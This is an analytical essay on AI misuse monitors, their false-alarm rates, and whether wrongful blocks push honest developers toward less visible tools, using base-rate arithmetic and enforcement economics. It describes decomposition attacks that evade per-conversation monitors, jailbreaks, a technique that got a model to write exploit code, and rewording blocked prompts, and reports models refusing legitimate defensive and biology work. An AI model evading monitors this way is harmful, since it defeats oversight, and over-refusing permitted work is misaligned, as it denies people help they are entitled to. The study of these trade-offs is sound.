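# Do false alarms from AI misuse monitors make developers less transparent?

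## What does a misuse monitor do, and what is a false alarm?

A misuse monitor is an automated system that looks for signs of harmful use of an AI model. Some monitors read a single request or the model's answer to it, while others look for patterns across an account. Providers, the companies that offer AI models, run monitors because a model that can help a hospital find security holes in its network can also help a criminal find them. Monitors miss some harmful requests, and they stop some legitimate work by people such as security engineers, biologists and programmers whose code merely looks suspicious.

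Such mistakes waste time, and they may also make developers less transparent. A developer (any person or organisation that builds, tests or investigates something with a provider's model) might react to being wrongly blocked by keeping fewer records, testing quietly, or switching to an unmonitored model. If many developers did so, monitoring would hide some of the activity it is meant to reveal. It isn't obvious that they do. Developers want privacy for many reasons unrelated to false alarms, including a simple dislike of being watched.

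### One request on its way through

Suppose a security engineer finds a flaw in her company's login server. She wants her manager to pay for the repair, so she asks a model, through the provider's programming interface (API), to write code proving that an attacker could exploit the flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection that such a request would meet: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and detection after the event.

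According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains Astra to refuse requests that its policies forbid while still allowing a good deal of dual-use work, meaning work that serves both defence and attack. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, it can switch on a stricter setting under which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. So the engineer could send the same request twice and get an answer the first time but a refusal the second, if her account's standing changed in between.

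Classifiers work during the conversation. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the words going in and out. A probe is a much smaller program that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. A probe takes so little computation that it can give a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and raise an alarm in the middle of a sentence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in test recordings of AI agents, against 72.7% for a text monitor. The threshold was set so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless recordings, which are harder to classify than most ordinary traffic.

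OpenAI uses both approaches. If Astra's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and then the text either resumes or stops for good. A fast classifier also sorts every conversation by topic and passes anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that classifies the answer using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. An early alarm may therefore not lead to a block, and the engineer might notice only a pause or nothing at all.

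A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can miss what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Providers respond by looking across sessions. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person. For its computer-use feature, which lets a model operate a computer, Anthropic described a system in 2025 that summarises activity, then summarises the summaries, and picks out users for human review.

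This later analysis can make honest specialists look suspicious. OpenAI's signs of escalating cyber misuse include vulnerability research at scale and repeated attempts to chain exploits together. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, may do both every working day.

### What can follow an alarm

An intervention is anything a provider does in response to an alarm, and some interventions harm users much more than others. The mildest is a delay. OpenAI says on a help page about GPT-5.6 that some requests need extra checks, after which the user sees either the answer or a notice that the content can't be shown. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends, even questions unrelated to biology or security. OpenAI adds that a notice doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

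Next is the block, or the milder fallback, in which the provider passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model, it said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it would tell users about a block and send the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that the same safeguards may trigger again if the user switches back to Fable while the original request is still in the conversation. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's current guide for API customers, the company charges for certain blocks even when the customer receives no output. These include biology blocks but not cybersecurity blocks.

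Account restrictions have wider effects. Under the API rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold can temporarily lose access to the affected models, and has to contact support to regain it before a seven-day period ends. If the customer labels each of its end users with an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access, so the engineer's one proof of concept could also block colleagues who have never written an exploit. In more serious cases, OpenAI may suspend or ban an account.

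A provider may also report misuse to outside parties. Anthropic has committed to notifying the US government when it identifies significant patterns of misuse. This is much narrower than reporting every flagged request, but a developer who reads the commitment may not know what counts as significant.

### The model's "no" and the monitor's "no"

Users tend to say "the AI refused" both when a model declines a request and when a monitor raises an alarm. A model that declines has given the user an answer, though an unwelcome one. An alarm is evidence that a separate system is reading the traffic, and it may count towards a later restriction. The two probably affect a developer's openness differently.

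Classifier blocks are easy to confuse with refusals by the model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells Anthropic's customers that the two are distinct, but that both are returned with the label "refusal". Another field can name the category of the block, but it is sometimes empty. A researcher who counts every response labeled "refusal" will therefore add the two together.

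Studies differ in how they score blocks by the system and refusals by the model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that work with both text and images, counts an error message or an empty response as a refusal by the system, and words such as "I cannot" near the start of the output as a refusal by the model. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which asks models to judge whether jokes are harmful, also recognises the difference, but scores a blocked or empty response as though the model had judged the joke harmful. Blocks affected well under 1% of its samples, so this had little effect on the results. On a cybersecurity test, where blocks are far more common, the same rule would record many of the monitor's blocks as the model's own judgements.

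*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 12.2% over 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. This is useful evidence that defenders don't get help they should get, but the rate alone doesn't show how much of the problem a better monitor would fix. The biology test that SecureBio ran on Astra has the same limitation. As OpenAI notes, it counts full blocks together with answers that avoid the question.

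After a conversation has fallen back to a substitute model once, Anthropic may send its later turns straight to that model for about an hour. A tester who records only the model she requested will then attribute the substitute's answers to the wrong model, an error that Bricken and colleagues specifically warn about.

For Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks for misconduct by the model rather than the user, such as deleting files without being asked. An automated safeguard may therefore stop a developer's agent partway through a long job without any suspicion of the developer.

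### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm on legitimate work, even if the monitor worked as intended. For example, OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability research by anyone outside its programme for vetted users, so a monitor that stops an honest but unvetted researcher has worked as designed and still raised a false alarm. Some false alarms are deliberate, because providers such as Anthropic choose to block certain requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

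People often confuse two measures of how common false alarms are. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate work that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Because misuse is rare, a monitor can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision.

Here is an invented example. A provider handles 100,000 legitimate sessions and 100 harmful ones. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags only 1% of the legitimate ones. That produces 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so

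$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 1000} \approx 8\%.$$

Eleven out of every twelve alarms flag someone who did nothing wrong. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than 90 of the 100,000 legitimate sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.09%. Catching more of the harmful sessions barely helps, since even a monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of only 9% with the same number of false alarms.

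Published calculations show the same effect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee harm from the early steps of a task, gives the example of 100 queries, 8 of them malicious, and a detector that is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless queries. Only 44% of its flags are correct, even though 8% is a high rate of malicious queries. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One of its detectors has a respectable overall score, yet it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contain an attack. When 0.1% do, which is roughly the rate in the invented example, only 0.4% of its alerts are correct, or about one in 250. Benchmarks tend to hide this effect because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, those built to study misuse contain a lot of it, though it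 is rare in practice.

False alarms need not stop most developers often. In the invented example, 99% of legitimate sessions pass without an alarm. But developers run many sessions, and one who runs 200, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of getting at least one.

False alarms won't be spread evenly across users either. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* finds that several detectors flag harmless cases more often when they resemble attacks. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 legitimate sessions are security research, and that 600 of the 1,000 false alarms occur in those sessions. The false-positive rate is then 30% for security researchers and about 0.4% for everyone else, even though the average is 1%. Security researchers are also the people whose records and tests outsiders would most like to see.

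### Who can see what

Observability is how much of a developer's use of an AI system is visible to someone who can check it. This might be the provider, the developer's employer, an auditor or the public, and each may see things the others can't.

| How the developer works | What the provider can see | What the employer can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company account with a provider | Requests and answers, and usually stored copies | Whatever the company logs | Whatever the company publishes |
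| Company account with zero data retention | Requests and answers during processing only | Whatever the company logs | Whatever the company publishes |
| Private account used for work | Requests and answers, but perhaps not whose work it is | Often nothing | Usually nothing |
| Open-weight model on the company's own machines | Nothing | Whatever the company logs | Whatever the company publishes |

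Zero data retention is an agreement that the provider won't store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. The monitor still runs under such an agreement. OpenAI, for example, still blocks individual requests from customers who have one. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run without its maker seeing how they use it. Smaller choices also affect what a provider can see. Anthropic, for example, lets its business customers decide whether to pass on scrambled identifiers for their own users, which help it locate a violation more precisely.

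Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that commercial models' APIs had blocked its analysis of material from a security incident, and that its team then used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that running a model locally preserves access to sensitive material but removes the provider's filter. The providers could no longer see the work, but Hugging Face still could, and the public knows about the switch because the company disclosed it. It would be misleading to call this a loss of transparency without specifying that the loss was to the providers.

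Developers can reduce observability in three main ways. They can stop keeping logs, or stop letting others keep them, so nobody can later reconstruct what happened. They can hide or drop their tests of an AI system, so a flaw may stay unknown to everyone who could fix it. Or they can move the work somewhere with less oversight, which is called displacement. Unlike the other changes, dropping a test leaves nothing to observe, so it won't show up in any company's logs.

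The question is whether a wrong intervention reduces observability more than monitoring alone would. Suppose two developers do the same legitimate work under the same monitor, with the same duties of confidentiality to their clients, and the monitor wrongly stops one and leaves the other alone. If the developer it stopped then keeps fewer logs, reports fewer tests or moves more work out of view than the other, the false alarm had an effect. If both do so equally, the cause is the monitoring or the clients. A law firm that insists on zero data retention before sending its first prompt, for instance, can't be reacting to a false alarm. A false alarm could also make a developer more observable, because OpenAI may respond to an alarm by inviting the user to apply for vetted access, and a developer who accepts has to prove who she is.

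## How often do monitors stop legitimate work?

There is no single rate at which monitors stop legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, more than 95% of sessions ran without a fallback, but biologists could hardly use the model for their work because the company chose to block almost every question about biology. Most of the figures below concern Fable 5 and its successors, and to interpret them, readers need to know which requests Anthropic wanted to block.

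### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

In an account of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, which it trains its classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until it can better limit access to known good users |
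| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing cryptographic protocols | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Proving that her company's login server has a flaw, as the security engineer wants to do, falls in the second row, so Fable 5 is designed to block it. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do this kind of work every day. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either. The first row also includes some legitimate work, since defenders regularly practise evading detection or copying data out of a network.

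The third row overlaps heavily with what Anthropic calls its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic wanted to offer the model's other abilities to everyone, and accepted that the larger margin would frustrate some users.

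The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only requests just past the classifier's boundary. If the classifier also blocks a wide band of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, the attacker usually gets something harmless instead of the dangerous material that a narrower margin would have exposed.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government put export controls on it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and investigated. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic said the technique had only gotten the model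 to do routine defensive work that the safeguards block out of caution.

Although Anthropic said the incident had exposed no special danger, it responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. It warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The likely reason is that programmers with no particular interest in security also ask models to find what is wrong with their code.

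### Deliberate blocks and mistakes

A developer sees the same notice and gets an answer from the same weaker model whether a classifier blocks harmless work deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic's documents differ on whether both count as false positives. When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic used the term for blocks within the safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, defines false positives more narrowly as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes deliberate blocks on harmless work such as honest penetration testing.

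Under the narrow definition, a monitor can have a low false-positive rate and still block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It also recommends against using the model for professional biology research, because the model blocks a large fraction of dual-use requests. If Anthropic intends to block virology, a virologist whose every request falls back to another model adds nothing to the false-positive rate.

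Both are alarms on legitimate work, so both count here, but they need different remedies. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, but it will block an honest penetration tester whose work the policy prohibits at least as reliably as before. Only changing the policy or giving her a way to prove who she is would help.

### The published rates

According to the figure given at launch, Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower. It also counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests and each flagged session had one alarm, alarms in 5% of sessions would mean alarms on 0.25% of requests.

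Harder technical work triggers more alarms. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, the model fell back for roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks using Opus 5% of the time should be compared with using it all of the time, because nobody was going to offer the public an unguarded Mythos. He still wants Anthropic to get the rate down to 1% and then 0.1%. His comparison is a good reply to complaints about lost capability, but it doesn't tell us much about how developers react, because being told that your request tripped a safeguard is a different experience from choosing the weaker model yourself.

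The largest cut came in August, when Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, spelling out harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. A later Anthropic announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the same improvement more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither document gives the rate before or after the change, so readers can't work out what share of questions triggered a fallback.

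For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer cyber interventions in the average session of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Part of this came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks the person looking is more often an attacker. The comparison is with Fable 5's previous safeguards. If those included July's classifier, some of the 60% reverses an increase Anthropic had introduced two months earlier.

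Anthropic tested the new safeguards on a sample of real cyber-related traffic that users had sent to two older models. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, and Anthropic compared how many of these each set of safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's. They blocked more than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Real traffic makes a much better test than invented prompts, but the model that picked out the defensive sessions was applying Anthropic's own policy, and the sample would miss developers who had already taken their security work elsewhere.

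Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic says on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that it still routes "many" cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, but gives no rate.

Reductions in false alarms are easier to find than the rates themselves. In 2025 Anthropic said it had cut false positives from its weapons-related safeguards tenfold since first describing them, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The next year it launched Fable 5 with its widest margin yet. A falling error rate on one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model's rate, because a more capable model gives the provider a reason to widen the margin again.

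Researchers who build monitors often use higher false alarm rates than a provider could accept. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations while allowing each to flag up to 10% of harmless test runs. They acknowledge that anyone running a monitor in practice can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

### A test with exam questions

One outside test gives absolute block rates. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned study from before the August update, used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exams. It ran each question separately through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. A script recorded a block whenever Claude Code returned a usage-policy error. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120 questions.

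| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The method is simple and mostly sound. Nobody had to judge whether an answer was a refusal, and the lack of alarms in mathematics and philosophy makes it unlikely that the setup triggered alarms regardless of the question. But the overall rate of 36% depends on how many of the chosen subjects are close to biology, so it isn't the rate for any real group of users. Three more subjects like philosophy would have lowered it to 26%.

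Fifteen questions is also a small sample. The study emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Even with no blocks in computer security, the true block rate there could be as high as 20%.

The study isn't quite right to call the biology result a misfire, because Anthropic had announced at launch that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. Presumably nobody at Anthropic thought it dangerous, but it was well within the area the company had decided to restrict for the time being. This won't have been obvious to a student using Claude Code, who would have seen an error about an apparent violation of the usage policy.

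### Who gets the alarms

Reports from individual users suggest that Fable 5's alarms were concentrated in a few fields. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched him from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session. In one session, he had typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Anthropic notes that its checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory and connected sources, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. This may explain what happened to Famulare, but that is a guess.

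Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, had similar trouble. He told CSO, in a story that longform.social carried, that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensics work to Opus 4.8. This was one person's initial testing, but Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so these would be false positives even on the narrow definition. Anthropic also warns on its help page that people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine cybersecurity tasks should "expect high fallback rates".

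In security, the alarms seem to depend on whether someone is doing the work or only asking about it. The exam questions on computer security all got through, but Lee's practical tasks did not. In biology, the August update created a similar divide. It mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and helped clinicians somewhat, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back. The average improved a great deal, but professional researchers gained much less and probably now make up a larger share of the people the safeguards stop.

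How often a monitor stops legitimate work may depend on the developer's account as well as her field. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce false positives. These signals should help an established customer more than a newcomer who sends the same request.

### Defenders who said they were defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, the source of the 12.2% refusal rate for cyber defenders, breaks that figure down by task and wording. The prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and the refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate monitor, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current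 systems.

The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means fixing weaknesses in a system's setup. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response, but none about log analysis. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

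All of these rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including "could be used for", so an answer that helped the student and added a warning might count as a refusal. When three of them read 200 answers, they found refusals in 35%, while the automatic method found them in 50%. Scaling the 12.2% down in proportion would be unreliable, because the 200 answers can hardly be a simple random draw from the set that produced that figure. The researchers describe them as randomly sampled, but the same automatic method found refusals in only 12.2% of that set.

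Most surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of student prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorised exercise, against 11.6% of prompts that didn't. To check whether the students who mentioned this were asking for riskier things, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused prompts without the statement of authorisation, while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate for the group fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often claim to be security researchers.

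I would put less weight on this than the headline numbers invite.

If the researchers resubmitted only the refused prompts, the refusal rate could not have risen, and some of those prompts might have been answered on a second try without any rewording. The published rates also imply that only about 130 of the 2,390 prompts stated authorisation, so the drop from 21.8% to 13.7% represents roughly ten answers. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, appears to be based on about ten prompts in total.

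Newer models may have moved in the other direction. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, which Anthropic treated as a drawback. It also found that the model rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. The audit didn't use real defenders' prompts, so it doesn't replicate the student study.

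The classifiers are a separate obstacle. Anthropic's policy is to block high-risk dual use until it can better limit access to known good users, so an honest penetration tester can't expect to get past the block just by saying she has permission. Anthropic advises people who return to Fable after a fallback that editing the earlier message often helps, but the edited version that works may reveal less about what the developer is doing.

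## Why would an honest developer avoid being seen?

A developer who can't get past a block by explaining herself can put up with it, or she can take the work somewhere the monitor can't see. If she only counts costs, she stays in view as long as

$$pNc + sL \le K.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the monitor wrongly blocks a session, *N* is the number of sessions she runs in a year, and *c* is what she loses in time and answer quality with each block. *s* is the chance that the provider suspends her account by mistake, and *L* is what she would lose if it did. *K* is what she gives up by taking the less visible route. If that route is an open-weight model on her own computer, *K* includes the price of the hardware, the setup time, and whatever she loses because the model is weaker.

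### The break-even point

Take a developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year, loses $40 to each block and could move for $1,500. These numbers are invented. If she has no fear of suspension, she breaks even at

$$p = \frac{K}{Nc} = \frac{1500}{1000 \times 40} = 3.75\%.$$

At a false-block rate of 1%, the blocks cost the developer $400 a year and she stays, but at 13% they cost $5,200 and she leaves. The cost of each block matters as much as the rate. If the fallback model's answers are nearly as good, so that a block costs her only $5, she will put up with any rate up to 30%.

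A developer can infer little about her own *p* from a provider's average rate. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the cloud company Box, says security teams "are not a representative sample of sessions". According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A real working day would include easier requests than those benchmark questions. Still, if the monitor stopped all 1,000 of a developer's sessions, she would gain by moving once each block cost her more than $1.50.

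If she also faces a 1% chance each year of a mistaken suspension that would cost her $50,000, her expected loss from suspension is $500 a year. That leaves $1,000 to cover blocks, so her break-even rate falls to 2.5%. At a 3% chance of suspension, that expected loss alone equals the whole $1,500. A cautious person would leave at lower rates than these, because she would pay more than $500 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $50,000.

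*L* can be much larger than the value of the AI service if the same account also holds the developer's email, photos and files. In November 2026 a developer posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, its AI coding tool. After the post went viral, other developers began asking whether it was safe to use Gemini on their main Google account (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google said that its anti-hijacking systems had made a mistake and that the ban had nothing to do with AI use. It also said that it responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity by disabling only that service, and only after a warning. A developer who believes this should lower her *L* from the loss of her whole account to the loss of one tool.

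This may have affected developers much as a false alarm from a misuse monitor would, though it wasn't one. The *p*, *s* and *L* in the formula are the developer's own estimates, so a story like this can raise her estimate of *s* over a weekend even if no monitor changes. She might respond by opening a second account for AI work, which is easy and may also hide her identity from the provider.

Public figures are little help to her in estimating *s*, the share of honest developers who lose their accounts. According to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which cites Anthropic's transparency report for the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded. To estimate *s*, she would need to know how many honest developers there are and how many of them Anthropic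 banned. She can't get the second number from the appeals, because some people with a good case never appeal and a failed appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

### Leaving in part, and not working at all

The formula assumes that a developer moves all of her sessions or none, but she can move only those she expects the monitor to stop. Suppose 100 of her 1,000 sessions are security work, which the monitor wrongly blocks 13% of the time, and it blocks 0.5% of the rest. She expects 17.5 blocks a year, costing $700, so she wouldn't pay $1,500 to move everything. But 13 of those blocks, worth $520, come from the security work. If she can move that part alone for $300, she will. The provider keeps her as a customer and still sees 900 of her sessions, so it can't tell from its count of accounts that the security work has gone.

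*K* can also be negative, for instance at a hospital whose lawyers want patient data to stay on its own machines. False alarms can only change the behaviour of developers whose *K* is positive but smaller than the burden of the alarms. Developers with a negative *K* would leave anyway, and those with a very large *K* will complain but stay.

The developer's least visible choice is to drop the work, in which case *K* is whatever the work was worth to her. Legal scholars call this chilling. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that a real chance of mistaken liability discourages desirable behaviour, and gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, notes that such lost opportunities are hard to observe directly, but thinks they may matter a great deal in total. A voluntary safety test seems especially vulnerable because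 most of its benefit goes to other people. If the test is worth $100 to the developer and $10,000 to everyone else, three blocks that cost her $40 each are enough to make her give it up.

### What the provider sees after people leave

When the people who get most of the false alarms leave, the monitor's figures improve. In the earlier example, there were 100,000 legitimate sessions and 100 harmful ones, and the monitor raised 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 8%. If 4,000 of the legitimate sessions are security work and the monitor wrongly flags 13% of them, they account for 520 of the false alarms. The other 480 come from wrongly flagging 0.5% of the remaining 96,000 sessions. With the costs above, the false-alarm rate for security developers is well above the break-even rate of 3.75%, and the rate for everyone else is well below it.

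| | Everyone stays | Security users leave | Security users and half the attackers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate sessions | 100,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 480 | 480 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 16% | about 9% |

After the security users leave, the false-positive rate halves and precision nearly doubles, even though the monitor is no better. The provider now sees none of the legitimate security work. If half of the attackers leave too, precision falls almost to its original level, and a provider that tracked only precision might think nothing had happened.

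The better figures could also lead to worse decisions. Anthropic says it can adjust the size of its safety margin, and a provider that had decided to keep false alarms under 1% would think it could widen the margin. That would raise *p* for the developers who had stayed and push some of them past their break-even points. Retraining the classifier could also go wrong, because it learns what honest security work looks like from examples, and recent traffic would contain fewer of them.

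A provider can avoid most of this distortion by running its old and new safeguards on the same stored sample of traffic, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. Developers who leave afterwards can't affect that comparison. A fall in alarms per live session is much harder to interpret, because either a better classifier or the departure of developers would produce it.

### The economics of hiding

Economists have a theory of why people hide from enforcement, but it is almost entirely about guilty people. It starts from Gary Becker's 1968 argument, summarised in *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), that a government can deter crime cheaply by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. This is because catching offenders requires police and investigators, while a fine only moves money from one person to another.

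Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added that offenders can spend money to lower their chance of punishment, so the highest possible fine isn't always the best one. Sanchirico gives the example of a $100,000 fine. Each percentage point an offender takes off her chance of detection saves her an expected $1,000, or $2,000 if the government doubles the fine. Heavier penalties therefore deter some people but make the rest try harder to avoid detection. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's model to a case in which hiding and public spending on detection reinforce each other, and finds that a harsher policy can lead to fewer arrests even as more people offend. Similarly, if an AI provider tightens its monitor and then sees fewer alarms, misuse may still have increased.

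Malik's arithmetic applies to innocent people as well as offenders. If a mistaken suspension would cost an honest developer $100,000, each percentage point she takes off its chance is worth $1,000 to her. Unlike her, an offender can also protect herself by no longer offending. Sanchirico expects innocent people to put effort into evidence too, but less than offenders do, because obeying the law is already their main protection.

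How well honesty protects a developer depends on the monitor. The monitor in the example above catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary programmers, so an ordinary programmer who stays honest is quite safe. It also flags 13% of honest security work, which gives developers who do that work much more reason to hide. If a classifier blocks nearly everything in a field, honesty gives almost no protection.

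In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled offenders who can report themselves instead of hiding. Someone who admits a harmful act pays a fixed sum. Someone who keeps quiet may be examined and, if found out, sanctioned. If the chance of examination is 10% and the sanction is $10,000, the authority can set the fixed sum at $1,000. Offenders then lose the same amount on average as they would without self-reporting, so deterrence doesn't change, but the authority no longer has to examine the people who report themselves.

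The basic model assumes that examinations never err, in which case an innocent person has nothing to fear. Kaplow and Shavell later let examinations make mistakes. Suppose an examination wrongly clears a guilty person with probability *q*₀ and wrongly condemns an innocent one with probability *q*₁. The expected cost of offending, over and above what an innocent person already risks, is

$$e(1-q_0)F - e\,q_1F = eF(1-q_0-q_1).$$

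A wrongful conviction weakens the incentive to stay honest as much as a wrongful acquittal does, because it makes honesty less rewarding, just as the acquittal makes crime more rewarding. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) credit this point to Png (1986).

Self-reporting does nothing for the innocent, who run the same risk with or without it. If examinations wrongly condemn 5% of innocent people, someone who has done nothing wrong expects to lose 10% × 5% × $10,000, or $50, so she has no reason to pay $1,000 to confess. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that if all the guilty confess, everyone the authority punishes for hiding an offence is innocent. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 10,000 commit the act and all of them report it. The authority examines a tenth of the other 9,000 and wrongly condemns 45. It still has to punish those 45, because otherwise the guilty would have no reason to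 confess.

*Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) combines the two ideas. Its violators can hide, as Malik's can, or report themselves and save what they would have spent on hiding. Sanchirico sees two limits to self-reporting. First, hiding costs some people less than others, so no single reduction in penalty for confessing suits everyone. Second, people can hide a large violation by confessing to a small one, if that stops an investigation that would have found the large one. He suggests this is one reason the violations that firms disclosed under a US environmental self-reporting programme were disproportionately minor.

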